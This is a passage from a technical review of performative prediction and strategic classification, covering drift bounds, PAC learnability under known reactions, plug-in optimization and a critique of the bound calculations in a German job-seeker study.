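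3. By the triangle inequality, each round's movement is at most the exogenous part plus the endogenous part, with a remainder proportional to the squared size of the action. Adding up the rounds and dividing by T gives the drift term.

The second step can be quite tight. For the forecast 0.3, the standard deviation of the loss is at most 0.192 as the default rate rises from 30% to 36%. Multiplying by 0.128 bounds the change in risk by about 0.0245, and the actual change is 0.024. The third step is looser because exogenous and endogenous movements may cancel, and because the remainder does not vanish if the learner keeps taking large actions.

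The two main terms are of the same order when C_T is about √T. Beyond that point, recording more losses at the same rate of drift does little to reduce the gap.

Zaichyk tested the drift term in two sets of simulations. The first estimated the mean of a five-dimensional normal distribution over 2,000 rounds, with exogenous drift, feedback, both or neither. The average change in risk per round was nearly linear in C_T/T (R² = 0.97). The second trained a small neural network on data from a "teacher" model that moved in response to the network's errors. In this set, a linear formula for the gap, with separate terms for sampling, exogenous drift and feedback, had an R² of 0.78. Zaichyk fitted the formula on runs of up to 3,200 rounds, and it also predicted the gap well in runs of 6,400.

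These results support adding the two kinds of drift, but the weight w came from the simulations, not from the theory. It was 2.89 in the first set and 3.85 in the second. An operator would therefore need to estimate w for its own system before using C_T to predict an error. Neither set of simulations used data from a deployed system.

### Why monitoring can understate drift

An operator rarely observes the whole distribution and may track only a few features, a model's outputs or rounded values. Zaichyk shows that the Fisher–Rao distance between the distributions of the monitored data is never greater than the distance between the full distributions. This holds for any fixed way of processing each record, including adding noise, because processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The total monitored movement over all rounds is therefore at most the total true movement.

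In a simulation with normally distributed data, Zaichyk compared three monitoring systems that kept different amounts of information. On average, they measured 76%, 55% and 33% of the true drift rate. All three showed the drift speeding up and slowing down at the right times, so they were more useful for detecting changes in the drift rate than for measuring it.

This result concerns the exact distributions of the monitored data, whereas estimates from samples can err in the opposite direction and overstate the movement. If the lender calculates the default rate from 1,000 new borrowers each month, sampling noise alone produces an average apparent movement of about 0.036 per month in Fisher–Rao distance. A monitored rate of movement is therefore evidence of drift only if it clearly exceeds what noise would produce, and a low rate does not show that the data are stable.

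### Whether the drift term is unavoidable

Zaichyk also states a matching lower bound, under which every estimator of R⁺ has a worst-case expected error of at least order max(T^(−1/2), C/T) for a certain class of processes with drift budget C. Neither the theorem nor its proof in Appendix A.6 restricts the estimator, and Zaichyk concludes that no method can avoid the drift term. My own check, which follows, suggests that this claim is wrong.

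The recorded average L̂ scores model θ_t on observation z_t. An operator could instead wait one round and score the same model on the next observation:

R̃ = (1/T) Σ ℓ(z_{t+1}; θ_t).

In Zaichyk's model, the history up to the end of round t determines both θ_t and Q_{t+1}, and z_{t+1} is then drawn from Q_{t+1}. Given that history, the expected value of ℓ(z_{t+1}; θ_t) is therefore R(θ_t, Q_{t+1}). The errors are martingale differences, so R̃ estimates R⁺ with an error of order T^(−1/2), whatever the value of C_T. An operator with only T observations has to leave out the last term, which adds at most 1/T to the error.

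For example, suppose the default rate alternates between 20% and 40%, and the lender's forecast always equals the current rate. The forecasts have an average risk of 0.20 when scored on the current round and 0.24 when scored on the next. The recorded average L̂ therefore stays about 0.04 below R⁺, however many rounds the lender records. With 10,000 rounds, the delayed average R̃ would be within 0.014 of R⁺, with 95% confidence.

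The error in the proof appears to come from adding up differences that can cancel. In each two-round block of the construction, the distribution moves a distance δ from a base point, in a positive or negative direction, and then returns. The proof compares two processes that move in opposite directions in many blocks, and adds up the absolute differences in risk. But R⁺ is an average, so the signs matter. If the risk responds equally in every block, a process that moves in the positive direction in one block and the negative direction in the next has the same R⁺, to first order in δ, as one that does the reverse, even though they differ in both blocks.

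Comparing a process that always moves up with one that always moves down would prevent the cancellation. With m blocks, their values of R⁺ differ by about mδ/T. But a learner can reliably tell the two processes apart from the data once mδ² is large, so δ can be at most of order 1/√m. The difference is then of order √m/T, which is at most T^(−1/2), so this repair recovers only the ordinary sampling term.

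Another problem with the construction is that the learner's actions determine the direction of each movement. Zaichyk includes these actions in the observed history, but the proof uses only the observations to measure how hard the processes are to tell apart. An operator that logs its actions could read the directions from the log.

None of this affects the upper bound. The term C_T/T limits how wrong L̂ can be for an operator that scores each model on the current round, but it does not limit every method. Delayed scoring requires waiting for outcomes, which could take a lender a year, and it estimates only the average risk over past rounds. A learner choosing a model for the next round must still rely on data from earlier distributions, and the lower bounds of Barve and Long and of Mazzetto and Upfal apply to that choice.

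## Training once when the form of the reaction is known

A company about to release its first model has no data on how people will react to it, but it may know what form the reaction will take. If it can write the reaction as a formula, it can use its existing records to estimate each candidate model's risk after deployment. Those records all come from one distribution, so the classical bounds apply again once the company adjusts each candidate's losses for the reaction. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify performative problems by how much the learner knows about the distribution map, and a learner with such a formula is among the best informed.

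### A linear reaction in the outcomes

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, by Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, studies classifiers whose predictions change outcomes but not features. The outcome Y and the prediction h(x) are each 1 or −1. If p(x) is the probability that Y = 1 before deployment, the probability afterwards is

a₁p(x) + a₂ when h(x) = 1, and a₃p(x) + a₄ when h(x) = −1.

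Setting p(x) to 1 or 0 shows what the constants mean. When the model predicts 1, a case that would have had outcome 1 without the model keeps it with probability a₁ + a₂, and one that would have had outcome −1 switches to 1 with probability a₂. The other two constants work the same way when the model predicts −1. If nobody reacts, a₁ and a₃ are 1 and the others are 0.

In one of their examples, a navigation app predicts whether a road will have heavy traffic (Y = 1). Drivers avoid roads where the app predicts heavy traffic and move to those where it predicts light traffic, so a₁ = a, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 1 − b and a₄ = b. With a = b = 0.2, a prediction of heavy traffic cuts the probability of heavy traffic to a fifth of its original value. A prediction of light traffic causes heavy traffic on a fifth of the roads that would otherwise have had light traffic.

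The company can now give each past record a penalty equal to the probability that a given prediction would be wrong after drivers react.

| Road in the past record | Penalty for predicting heavy traffic | Penalty for predicting light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Quiet | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In general, the penalties for predicting 1 are 1 − a₁ − a₂ if the past outcome was 1 and 1 − a₂ if it was −1. For predicting −1, they are a₃ + a₄ and a₄, respectively. Kirev and colleagues call a classifier's average penalty over the sample its performative empirical risk. For a road with features x, the expected penalty for predicting heavy traffic is 1 − a₂ − a₁p(x), which is also the probability that the prediction will be wrong after deployment. For predicting light traffic, the expected penalty and the probability of error are both a₃p(x) + a₄. The average penalty is therefore an unbiased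 estimate of the performative risk, even though the company has never deployed the classifier.

The table also shows that this is an ordinary classification problem in which the two kinds of error have unequal losses. Choosing the wrong column adds 0.2 to the loss on a busy road and 0.8 on a quiet one. The app should therefore predict heavy traffic only where p(x) is above 0.8, whereas without a reaction the threshold would be 0.5.

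Suppose half of the records are for main roads, which are busy 60% of the time, and half are for side streets, which are busy 10% of the time. Ordinary training predicts heavy traffic on main roads and light traffic on side streets. This classifier is wrong in 25% of past cases but would be wrong in 58% after deployment. Predicting light traffic everywhere is wrong in 35% of past cases and would be wrong in 48% after deployment. No other classifier would have a lower error rate after deployment.

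### Why learnable classes stay learnable

A class of classifiers is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some algorithm can get as close as we like to the lowest risk in the class, with as high a probability as we like, given enough independent examples from any distribution. Kirev and colleagues apply the same definition to performative risk, with all the examples drawn before deployment. Their proof follows the classical one. The penalties already account for the reaction, so the ghost sample can also be drawn before deployment.

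This gives a bound in terms of the complexity of the penalties, and Kirev and colleagues then relate that to the complexity of the classifiers. Each penalty is the sum of a constant, a multiple of Y, a multiple of h(x) and a multiple of Y·h(x). The first two parts are the same for every classifier, so they give no classifier an advantage in matching the coin tosses. In the last part, a fair coin toss multiplied by Y is still a fair coin toss, so Y adds no complexity. The penalties are therefore at most a constant times as complex as the classifiers.

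For the classifier ĥ with the lowest performative empirical risk, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

PR(ĥ) − min over h of PR(h) ≤ C · Radₙ + K · √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

where C = |2 − a₁ − 2a₂ − a₃ − 2a₄| + |a₁ + a₃|, and K is another constant that depends on a₁ to a₄. Here Radₙ measures how well the classifiers' predictions, rather than their losses, match the coin tosses on the actual sample. Its expected value is at most of order √(VC/n), which tends to zero whenever the VC dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is also the condition for ordinary PAC learnability, so every class that is learnable without a reaction stays learnable when the learner knows that the reaction is linear and what its constants are.

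The coefficient C is twice the largest change in penalty that switching a prediction can cause. In the traffic example, the largest change is 0.8, which occurs on a quiet road, so C is 1.6. Without a reaction, switching a prediction always changes the penalty by 1, so C is 2. Penalties are probabilities and can differ by at most 1, so no reaction of this form can raise C above 2.

With C at 1.6, the company needs only 64% as many records to reduce the complexity term to a given size. The total bound improves less, because K falls only from 4.83 to 4.46. With 1,000 records, 95% confidence and a Radₙ of 0.05, the bound on excess risk is 0.29, compared with 0.33 without a reaction.

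A low C does not mean that the classifier will be accurate. The best one in the traffic example is wrong 48% of the time. If people's reactions turned every outcome into a fair coin toss, C would be zero, because all classifiers would have the same risk of 0.5. The comparison with 2 also depends on the form of the bound. For 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 records, a second theorem by Kirev and colleagues gives a margin of 0.080 for the traffic example and 0.073 without a reaction, so the reaction appears to make learning harder. However, that theorem overestimates the range of the penalties, which run from 0.2 to 1. Using the true range would reduce the traffic example's margin to 0.058.

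### The cost of uncertain constants

In practice the learner would get the constants from experiments like those described earlier, and would know only an interval for each. Let w be the total width of the four intervals. Kirev and colleagues show that a learner who picks any value from each interval adds at most 2w to the bound on excess risk. Picking the midpoints reduces this to w.

Part of this extra error is unavoidable. Suppose a road is busy half the time, b is 0.5, and the company knows only that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the app predicts light traffic, it is wrong 75% of the time. If it predicts heavy traffic, it is wrong 80% of the time when a is 0.4 and 70% of the time when a is 0.6. The right choice depends on a, but records from before deployment have the same distribution in both cases. For at least one of these two values, any algorithm therefore makes the wrong choice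 at least half the time, and each wrong choice raises the app's error rate by 5 percentage points.

Kirev and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any algorithm, some reaction within the intervals makes the excess risk at least w/4 with probability at least one half. When w is 0.2, the lower bound is 0.05, and the upper bound for a learner who uses midpoints adds 0.2. More old records cannot reduce either figure.

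### Accuracy under simulated reactions

Kirev and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on three datasets. The first contained 5,000 synthetic cases with two features. The reaction was a placebo effect in which some patients who would have recovered got worse after a bad prognosis. The other two contained records of borrowers from a Kaggle credit competition and Californians' incomes from the Folktables census data. None of the datasets recorded a real reaction. For the credit and income data, the researchers estimated each person's original probability with a random forest and then applied the linear formula.

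The two methods were about equally accurate when the reaction was weak. As the reaction grew stronger, the performative method became more accurate than the other and eventually reached 100% accuracy by exploiting the reaction. When the reaction is strongest in the credit and income tests, every outcome becomes 1 whatever the model predicts, so a model that always predicts 1 is never wrong. In the placebo test, every bad prognosis comes true, so a doctor could be perfectly accurate by telling all patients that they will get worse.

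The method was also given the exact constants, so the experiments do not show how it would perform if real reactions were not linear. They also include a simulation of repeated retraining, which never stabilised in one of two settings.

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest average penalty, which is usually too hard to compute. The researchers instead minimised a smooth substitute based on the logistic loss. This substitute is guaranteed to be convex and to lie above the true penalty if a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ + 2a₄ is at least 2 and a₁ + a₃ is not negative. In the traffic example the first sum is 1.4, and on any road that is busy less than 60% of the time, the substitute falls without limit as the app becomes more confident of light traffic. A standard logistic loss with a weight of 0.2 on busy roads and 0.8 on quiet ones would avoid this.

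### When the features change too

Kirev and colleagues extend the method to reactions that change both features and outcomes. For each candidate h, they weight a past mistake on (x, y) by the density ratio, which is how much more common that example would be after the deployment of h than before. The weighted average is again an unbiased estimate of performative risk. If the ratio never exceeds M, the excess risk is at most

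2M · Radₙ + 6.83M · √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

Tripling M requires nine times as many records for the same guarantee. With M = 3 and 100,000 records, the second term is about 0.10 at 95% confidence. No finite M exists if the reaction creates examples that could not occur before.

An anonymous reviewer found an error in the original proof, and the researchers repaired it by assuming that the ratio at (x, y) depends on the classifier only through its prediction for x. Otherwise, two classifiers with almost identical predictions could shift the data in very different ways, so a simple class of classifiers could have an arbitrarily complex class of weighted losses.

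Under the new assumption, the theorem covers cutoff rules and linear classifiers only when the features do not react to the choice of model, though the outcomes may. Suppose a lender chooses a cutoff on a credit score. Moving the cutoff from 600 to 610 can now change the density ratio only for scores between 600 and 610. Total probability must be 1 under both cutoffs, so the share of borrowers in that range must also be the same under both. Since this holds for every pair of cutoffs, the distribution of scores after deployment cannot depend on the cutoff. The same is true of linear classifiers with several features.

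The paper's hiring example breaks this rule. Its formula keeps the original normal density for test scores at which the firm would hire and uses a different normal density for the rest. If the original has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the replacement has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.9, and the firm hires above 0, the probabilities add up to only 0.63.

### Fitting the formula first

Lin and Zrnic, in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, assume that the learner can choose a family of possible reactions but does not know which member is right or whether the family contains the true one. The learner first deploys randomly chosen models and fits the reaction to the resulting data, as in the method of Miller and colleagues described earlier. It then deploys the model that would have the lowest performative risk if the fitted reaction were correct.

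Unlike Kirev and colleagues' method, this one needs data from many deployments, but it needs no more data once the learner has fitted the reaction.

Its excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors. The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best fit that unlimited data would give. The statistical error is the largest difference, again over all models, between the risk under that fit and the risk under the fit from the actual sample. The proof is the same as for ordinary excess risk, except that the sum of the two errors replaces the largest gap Δ.

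In the earlier coin example, the true probability of heads was 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², and the straight line fitted to it had a slope of 0.25. The best forecast under the fitted line is 0.75, which has a true performative risk of 0.219, compared with 0.200 for the optimal forecast of 1. The misspecification error is 0.05, so the theorem bounds the excess risk at 0.10, and the actual excess is 0.019. Even with the wrong formula, the risk is lower than the 0.228 that results from retraining to the stable forecast of 0.649.

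The effect of misspecification is also limited if the formula is right for most people. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the formula describes 95% of people exactly, then each model's risk is off by at most 0.05, however the other 5% behave, and misspecification adds at most 0.10 to the excess risk.

The statistical error shrinks roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of parameters in the reaction formula and n is the number of data points. Methods that assume no formula avoid misspecification, but their error can shrink far more slowly. Lin and Zrnic cite one whose excess risk shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters in the predictive model. With d = 10 and 50,000 data points, that rate is 0.37, while 1/√n is 0.004, ignoring constants. In their simulations, the plug-in method's excess risk quickly levelled off at a value that depended on how wrong the formula was,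 while a method without a formula improved slowly.

Parameters with low excess risk can still be far from the optimal ones. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds this distance when either the true or the fitted performative risk is strongly convex. The learner knows the formula for the fitted risk, so it can check whether that risk is strongly convex.

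### Deriving the reaction from people's costs

In strategic classification, the formula follows from assuming that people change their features to get the best result net of cost, while their outcomes stay the same. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) supposes that a person with features x gains r from a positive decision and incurs a cost c(z; x) to present features z instead. The value of r can vary from person to person, and it is negative for someone who prefers a negative decision.

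Ordinary training can fail badly here. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to lending. Half of the applicants have record A and will default, and the other half have record B and will repay. Applicants with record A can present record B, and those with record B can upgrade to C, but those with record A cannot reach C. The rule that fits the old data accepts B and rejects A. Once the lender deploys it, everyone with record A presents record B, and the lender accepts all the defaulters. If the lender instead accepts only C, the applicants who will repay upgrade to C, the defaulters cannot, and the error is zero.

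To find such a rule from old data, the lender replaces each candidate h with its effective classifier, which accepts x if someone with features x would present features that h accepts. The performative risk of h is the ordinary risk of its effective classifier on the original distribution. The classical theory therefore applies to the class of effective classifiers, whose VC dimension is called the strategic VC dimension (SVC). A sample of order (SVC + ln(1/δ))/t² is enough to bring the excess risk below t. When everyone wants a positive decision, Zhang and Conitzer prove that no algorithm can do this with fewer examples, up to a constant factor.

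Suppose each classifier is a cutoff on a credit score that borrowers can raise by up to 20 points. A cutoff of 620 then acts like a cutoff of 600 on the original scores, so the effective classifiers are also cutoffs and both dimensions are 1.

In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a class whose VC dimension and strategic VC dimension differ. Suppose three borrowers have scores of 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, and each of the eight possible groups of them, including the empty group, has its own rule. The rule accepts only one exact score near each member, and the digits after the decimal point identify the group. For example, the rule for the first and third borrowers accepts 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for the first and second accepts 1.11 and 2.11. No score satisfies two rules, so if one rule accepts a pair of scores, no other rule accepts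 just one of them. The VC dimension is therefore 1. But if borrowers can change their scores by up to ⅓, each member of a group can reach a score that its rule accepts, and nobody else can. The eight rules then produce all eight patterns of acceptance for the three borrowers, so the strategic VC dimension is at least 3. The same construction works for any number of borrowers, and Filmus and colleagues extend it to a single class whose VC dimension is 1 but whose strategic VC dimension is infinite for every distance that borrowers can move.

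The strategic VC dimension can also be lower than the ordinary one. Zhang and Conitzer consider a charity that selects customers by their savings, which customers can understate but not overstate. Anyone with more than the lowest balance the charity accepts can qualify by hiding some money, so every rule acts as a cutoff. The strategic VC dimension is therefore 1, even if the class contains every possible rule and has an infinite VC dimension. This result depends on counting only wrong decisions as errors. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) uses a different strategic loss, for which the corresponding dimension is never lower than that of the original class.

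Several conditions prevent an explosion in complexity. For linear classifiers with d features, Sundaram and colleagues show that the strategic VC dimension is d + 1, the same as the ordinary one, if the cost of a change is a norm that is the same for everyone. If the norm can differ between people, the strategic dimension can be infinite with only two features. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that if each person has at most k alternatives, the strategic dimension is at most about log k times the ordinary one. Filmus and colleagues show that a class remains learnable whenever formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both its rules and the possible changes. This condition covers most classifiers in practical use, but their most general bound includes an unspecified constant, so a lender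 cannot use it to work out how many records to collect.

Finding the best rule can be computationally hard even when few records are enough to learn it. Sundaram and colleagues give an efficient method for linear classifiers when the cost is the same for everyone and some rule classifies the data perfectly. The method requires that everyone who should be rejected wants acceptance at least as much as everyone who should be accepted. With arbitrary preferences, finding a rule with the lowest strategic error on the sample is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

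These methods require the original features of the people in the training sample. A lender that already uses a model may see only the altered features. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues point out that if the lender knows which changes are possible, it can recover the originals by accepting everyone, or no one, while it collects data. Applicants then have no reason to change anything, but the lender must either lend to every bad borrower or reject every good one.

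## Training on a sample that has already reacted

After a trial run, a company has data on people who reacted to its model, but it may have no formula for how they reacted. Rodemann and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove bounds for a company that retrains on such data. They assume a limit on the size of the reaction but nothing about its form. Because the company cannot correct its data without a formula, the bounds have to allow for the worst reaction within that limit.

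The company draws n people at random from a population with distribution P₀ and fits a model θ̂₀ to their records. It then shows predictions to the same n people, at most m of whom change their features, their outcomes or both. The company refits the model to the changed records and may repeat the cycle. Nobody new joins the sample, unlike when a model is retrained on newly drawn samples.

The theory makes four assumptions:

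- No two possible records are more than a distance D apart.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters.
- The loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit change in the data or the parameters, and its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the data.
- If the model or the current distribution changes, the next distribution moves by at most ε times the sum of the two changes.

The bounds use the Wasserstein distances W_p, and Rodemann and colleagues allow any p from 1 to 2. W_p is the p-th root of the smallest possible average, over all ways of moving one distribution onto the other, of the p-th power of the distance each bit of mass travels. W₁ is the distance used so far. If 3% of the records each move a distance D, W₁ is at most 0.03D, while W₂ can be as large as √0.03 · D, or about 0.17D.

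### From distance to risk

Suppose the company fits θ̂ after its sample has reacted T times. The excess risk of θ̂ on the original population is the sum of three differences: (1) the risk of θ̂ on the population minus its risk on the original sample, (2) the risk of θ̂ on the original sample minus that of θ̂₀, and (3) the risk of θ̂₀ on the original sample minus the lowest risk attainable on the population. The classical theory bounds the third, and the proof bounds the first two in three steps.

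1. A theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin limits the distance between a random sample and its population. With probability at least 1 − δ, that distance is at most (ln(C_a/δ)/(C_b n))^(1/ν), where ν is the dimension of the data and C_a and C_b are constants that the theorem does not specify.
2. The first reaction changes at most m records, each by at most D, so it moves the sample by at most (m/n)^(1/p) D. Let L be the most that the best-fitting parameters can move per unit shift in the data, which is at most β/γ. A shift of size w then changes the next model by at most Lw, so the next reaction moves the sample by at most ε(w + Lw). Each shift is therefore at most g = ε(1 + L) times the previous one, and the total shift is at most G_T (m/n)^(1/p) D, where G_T = 1 + g + … + g^(T−1).
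3. For any fixed model, the risks on two distributions differ by at most L_ℓ times the distance between them, so step 1 limits the first difference. For the second, the parameters of θ̂ and θ̂₀ differ by at most L times the total shift in step 2, so their fits to the original sample differ by at most L_ℓL times that shift.

Adding the three parts gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R(θ̂, P₀) − min over θ of R(θ, P₀) ≤ L_ℓ (ln(C_a/δ)/(C_b n))^(1/ν) + L_ℓ L G_T (m/n)^(1/p) D + (2FL_ℓ/√n)(12C + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

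In the last term, F is the size of the largest possible prediction and C measures the flexibility of the class. C is the integral of √(ln N(r)) over r from 0 to 1, where N(r) is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class makes predictions within r of one of them.

The first and last terms shrink as the sample grows. Halving the last term takes four times as much data, but halving the first takes 2^ν times as much, which is 16 times in four dimensions and about 270 million times in 28. The middle term does not shrink if the response rate m/n stays the same.

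Rodemann and colleagues interpret the middle term as a trade-off between changing people's lives and learning from their data. If a job centre helps more of its clients, its records become a worse guide to new clients it has not yet helped.

### Five rounds of reaction

The factor G_T depends on whether each reaction is smaller than the last. The table uses the 3.0% response rate from the German study described below.

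| g = ε(1 + L) | G_T after five rounds | Limit on the shift in W₁ | Limit on the shift in W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.06D | 0.34D |
| 1 | 5 | 0.15D | 0.87D |
| 1.5 | 13.2 | 0.40D | 2.29D |

If g < 1, G_T is at most 1/(1 − g) for any number of rounds. Requiring g < 1 is stricter than requiring εβ/γ < 1 because the next distribution depends on the current data as well as on the model.

The last entry in the table is useless, since no distance can exceed D. Counting changed records gives a better bound. If at most m records change per round, at most 5m can differ from the originals after five rounds, so the shift is at most (5m/n)^(1/p) D. This bound is 0.15D in W₁ and 0.39D in W₂ for any ε and L.

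### When the population reacts too

Once the company releases the model, the relevant target becomes the excess risk on the shifted population. The company does not know what share of the population will react, so Rodemann and colleagues estimate it from the trial. Their upper limit for this share is

ŝ = m/n + q √((m/n)(1 − m/n)/n),

where q is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With the study's figures, ŝ is 3.13%. The bound on the excess risk is then the previous bound plus

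(1 + L_ℓ + L_ℓL) D ŝ^(1/p).

The extra term covers two effects of the population's shift, which can raise the model's risk and lower the best attainable risk. The first effect is at most L_ℓDŝ^(1/p), so the 1 in the printed formula should be L_ℓ. The proof bounds the second by L_ℓ(1 + L)Dŝ^(1/p), which is larger than necessary. The best model for the shifted population has a risk at most L_ℓDŝ^(1/p) higher on the original population, and the lowest risk on the original population cannot exceed that model's risk there. The second effect is therefore also at most L_ℓDŝ^(1/p), and an extra term of 2L_ℓDŝ^(1/p) is enough.

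If the company then retrains on the whole population, the bound on cumulative excess risk in a further theorem grows by L_ℓLDŝ^(1/p) every round. The bound therefore grows without limit even when retraining converges and the actual cumulative excess risk levels off, as the lender's did.

The limit ŝ assumes that each person reacts independently and, like the other bounds, that the test users are a random sample of the population. It also uses a normal approximation, which fails when few people react. For example, ŝ is zero if none of 100 test users reacts, but this would happen 13% of the time in a population where 2% react.

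Rodemann and colleagues suggest tightening the limit by pooling all T rounds of the trial, as if the company had observed Tn independent people, although the same n people take part in every round. If the same people react each time, five rounds contain no more information about the population than one, yet the formula divides the margin by √5.

### A sample that confirms and a population that defies

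The bounds have to cover a particularly misleading case, in which the people sampled make the model's predictions come true and the population does the opposite. In the paper's routing example, drivers in San Francisco trust the app and behave as it predicted, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area defy it.

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of people in both the sample and the population, and 3% of each group then react to it. If everyone who reacts in the sample turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the measured error rate falls to 17%. If everyone who reacts in the population turns a right prediction into a wrong one, the true error rate rises to 23%, which leaves a gap of 6 percentage points, twice the response rate.

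For classes in which a model's prediction changes by at most L_f per unit change in the features, Rodemann and colleagues bound the generalisation gap between the two reacted groups by

(48/√n)(C_∞ + L_ℓL_f D^p/ρ^(p−1)) + F√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 2L_ℓρ.

Here ρ is the larger of the limits on how far the sample and the population can shift, and C_∞ is a version of C based on the largest difference between two models' predictions. The proof takes the highest risk on any distribution within ρ of the original population and subtracts the lowest risk on any distribution within ρ of the original sample. Adding and subtracting the highest risk on any distribution within ρ of the original sample splits the result into two differences.

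The difference between the highest and lowest risks around the sample is at most 2L_ℓρ, because any two distributions within ρ of the sample are at most 2ρ apart. The other difference is between the highest risk around the population and the highest risk around the sample. A duality theorem rewrites each highest risk as an average over the original distribution, in which every record moves to the point that maximises its loss minus a penalty of λ times the p-th power of the distance moved. The classical argument then applies to these adjusted losses. λ can be as large as L_ℓL_f/ρ^(p−1), so with p = 2 the first term of the bound grows as the reaction gets smaller.

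In many applications this worst case cannot occur. Suppose each person's reaction depends only on their own record and the model, and the company picks test users at random. If the model was chosen in advance, the test users after reacting are a random sample of the population after it reacts, so the ordinary Hoeffding margin applies. The worst case matters more when people affect one another, as drivers do, or when the test users differ from everyone else.

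### The German job-seeker study

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a 2% sample of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017, which has more than 60 million rows. The task is to predict whether a job seeker will remain unemployed for a given period. Public employment services use such forecasts to decide who gets scarce places on training courses. If a course succeeds, it makes a forecast of long unemployment less accurate.

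The first part of the study follows n = 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. After 14 days, m = 1,816 of them had changed at least one feature, a response rate of 3.0%. The researchers reduced 28 features to four and fitted a logistic regression. They then bounded the gap between the refitted model's risk on the original population and its average loss on the changed records. This bound takes the first two terms of the excess-risk bound but drops the factor L from the second:

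L_ℓ [(ln(C_a/δ)/(C_b n))^(1/ν) + G_T (m/n)^(1/p) D].

The reported total is 0.307 nats at 95% confidence, with 0.0175 for sampling and 0.290 for the reaction. Nats are the unit of log loss, which is −ln q for a forecast that gives probability q to what actually happens.

The people, their features and the 1,816 changes are real, but the records do not include any model's predictions, so Rodemann and colleagues have to assume that predictions caused the changes. Some of these people would have changed a feature within two weeks anyway. The count may also be too low, because the theorem's m includes people whose outcome changed but whose features did not. They describe the calculation as an illustration and note that a real application would need records of past predictions.

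### How informative 0.3 nats would be

A forecast of 50% for everyone has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on any population. If the gap is bounded by 0.307, the average training loss must therefore be below 0.39 to guarantee that the model beats this forecast.

A constant forecast equal to the overall rate is harder to beat than a coin flip. If 90% of people remain unemployed over the period, forecasting 90% for everyone gives a log loss of 0.33. A model with a training loss of 0.32 would have a guaranteed risk of at most 0.63, which beats the coin flip but not the constant forecast. The study's model was a weak predictor. Between one person who stayed unemployed and one who did not, it gave the first the higher predicted risk only 60% to 65% of the time.

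The appendices do not support the figure of 0.307. In the main text, the sampling term has the exponent 1/p in this bound (Corollary 3.8) but 1/ν in the excess-risk bound (Theorem 3.7). The correct exponent is 1/ν, because the corollary's proof uses the same distance limit as the theorem and the appendix restates the corollary with 1/ν. The worked calculation uses an exponent of 1/2, which gives a sampling term of 0.0175. With 1/ν = 1/4, the term is 0.20.

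The 1/2 appears to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which the exponent was p/ν, or 2/4 with the study's values. Fournier and Guillin's theorem bounds the p-th power of the distance with that exponent, and taking the p-th root gives 1/ν.

A separate calculation rules out 0.0175 as a general limit. If the four features were uniformly distributed over a unit cube, the volume argument used earlier for ten features would put the distance between a sample of 60,147 people and its population at 0.018 or more. Multiplying by the study's L_ℓ of 2.24 gives at least 0.040, which exceeds 0.0175.

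The reaction term has a similar problem. The calculation multiplies √(m/n) by 5/3, but the multiplier should be 5 because L_ℓ and D are both √5. The earlier shift limit also divided by 1 + L, which the study takes to be 3. The current limit does not, so the reaction term should be 0.87.

| Calculation | Sampling | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| With exponent 1/ν | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
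| With exponent 1/ν and multiplier 5 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| The same, using W₁ instead of W₂ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A total of 1.07 is uninformative, because even a model with zero training loss could still do worse than a coin flip under this bound. Most of the excess comes from using W₂. Converting distance to risk requires only W₁, for which the shift is at most (m/n)D instead of √(m/n)D.

Even the last row is not a valid guarantee, because the study sets C_a and C_b to 1 without justification. It also calculates L_ℓ from how fast the loss changes with the parameters, but these two terms depend on how fast the loss changes with the data. For logistic regression, that rate grows with the norm of the coefficient vector. The study allows each coefficient to range from −1,000 to 1,000, so L_ℓ could be 2,000 or more.

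The study's value for L is also doubtful. The study assumes that regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, makes the loss 1-strongly convex. But scikit-learn, which it uses, adds this penalty to the sum of the losses, so the penalty on the average loss is about 60,000 times smaller and L could be far larger than 2. A larger L would not affect the corrected totals, which involve only one reaction, but it would affect the excess-risk bound and any later rounds.

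### Simulated training places

The second part of the study starts from real records of 41,585 people who had been unemployed for 60 days, and simulates everything that follows. A model ranks them by predicted risk, and between the top 1% and the top 50% get a training place. The researchers assume that training always works, so they relabel everyone who gets a place as "not job-seeking". They retrain the model on the altered sample and then suppose the employment agency applies the same policy throughout Germany.

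In the study's plot, the bound on the gap between the two reacted groups rises as the agency trains more people. Rodemann and colleagues read this as the trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. The plot shows an upper limit on the gap, though, not the model's measured error.

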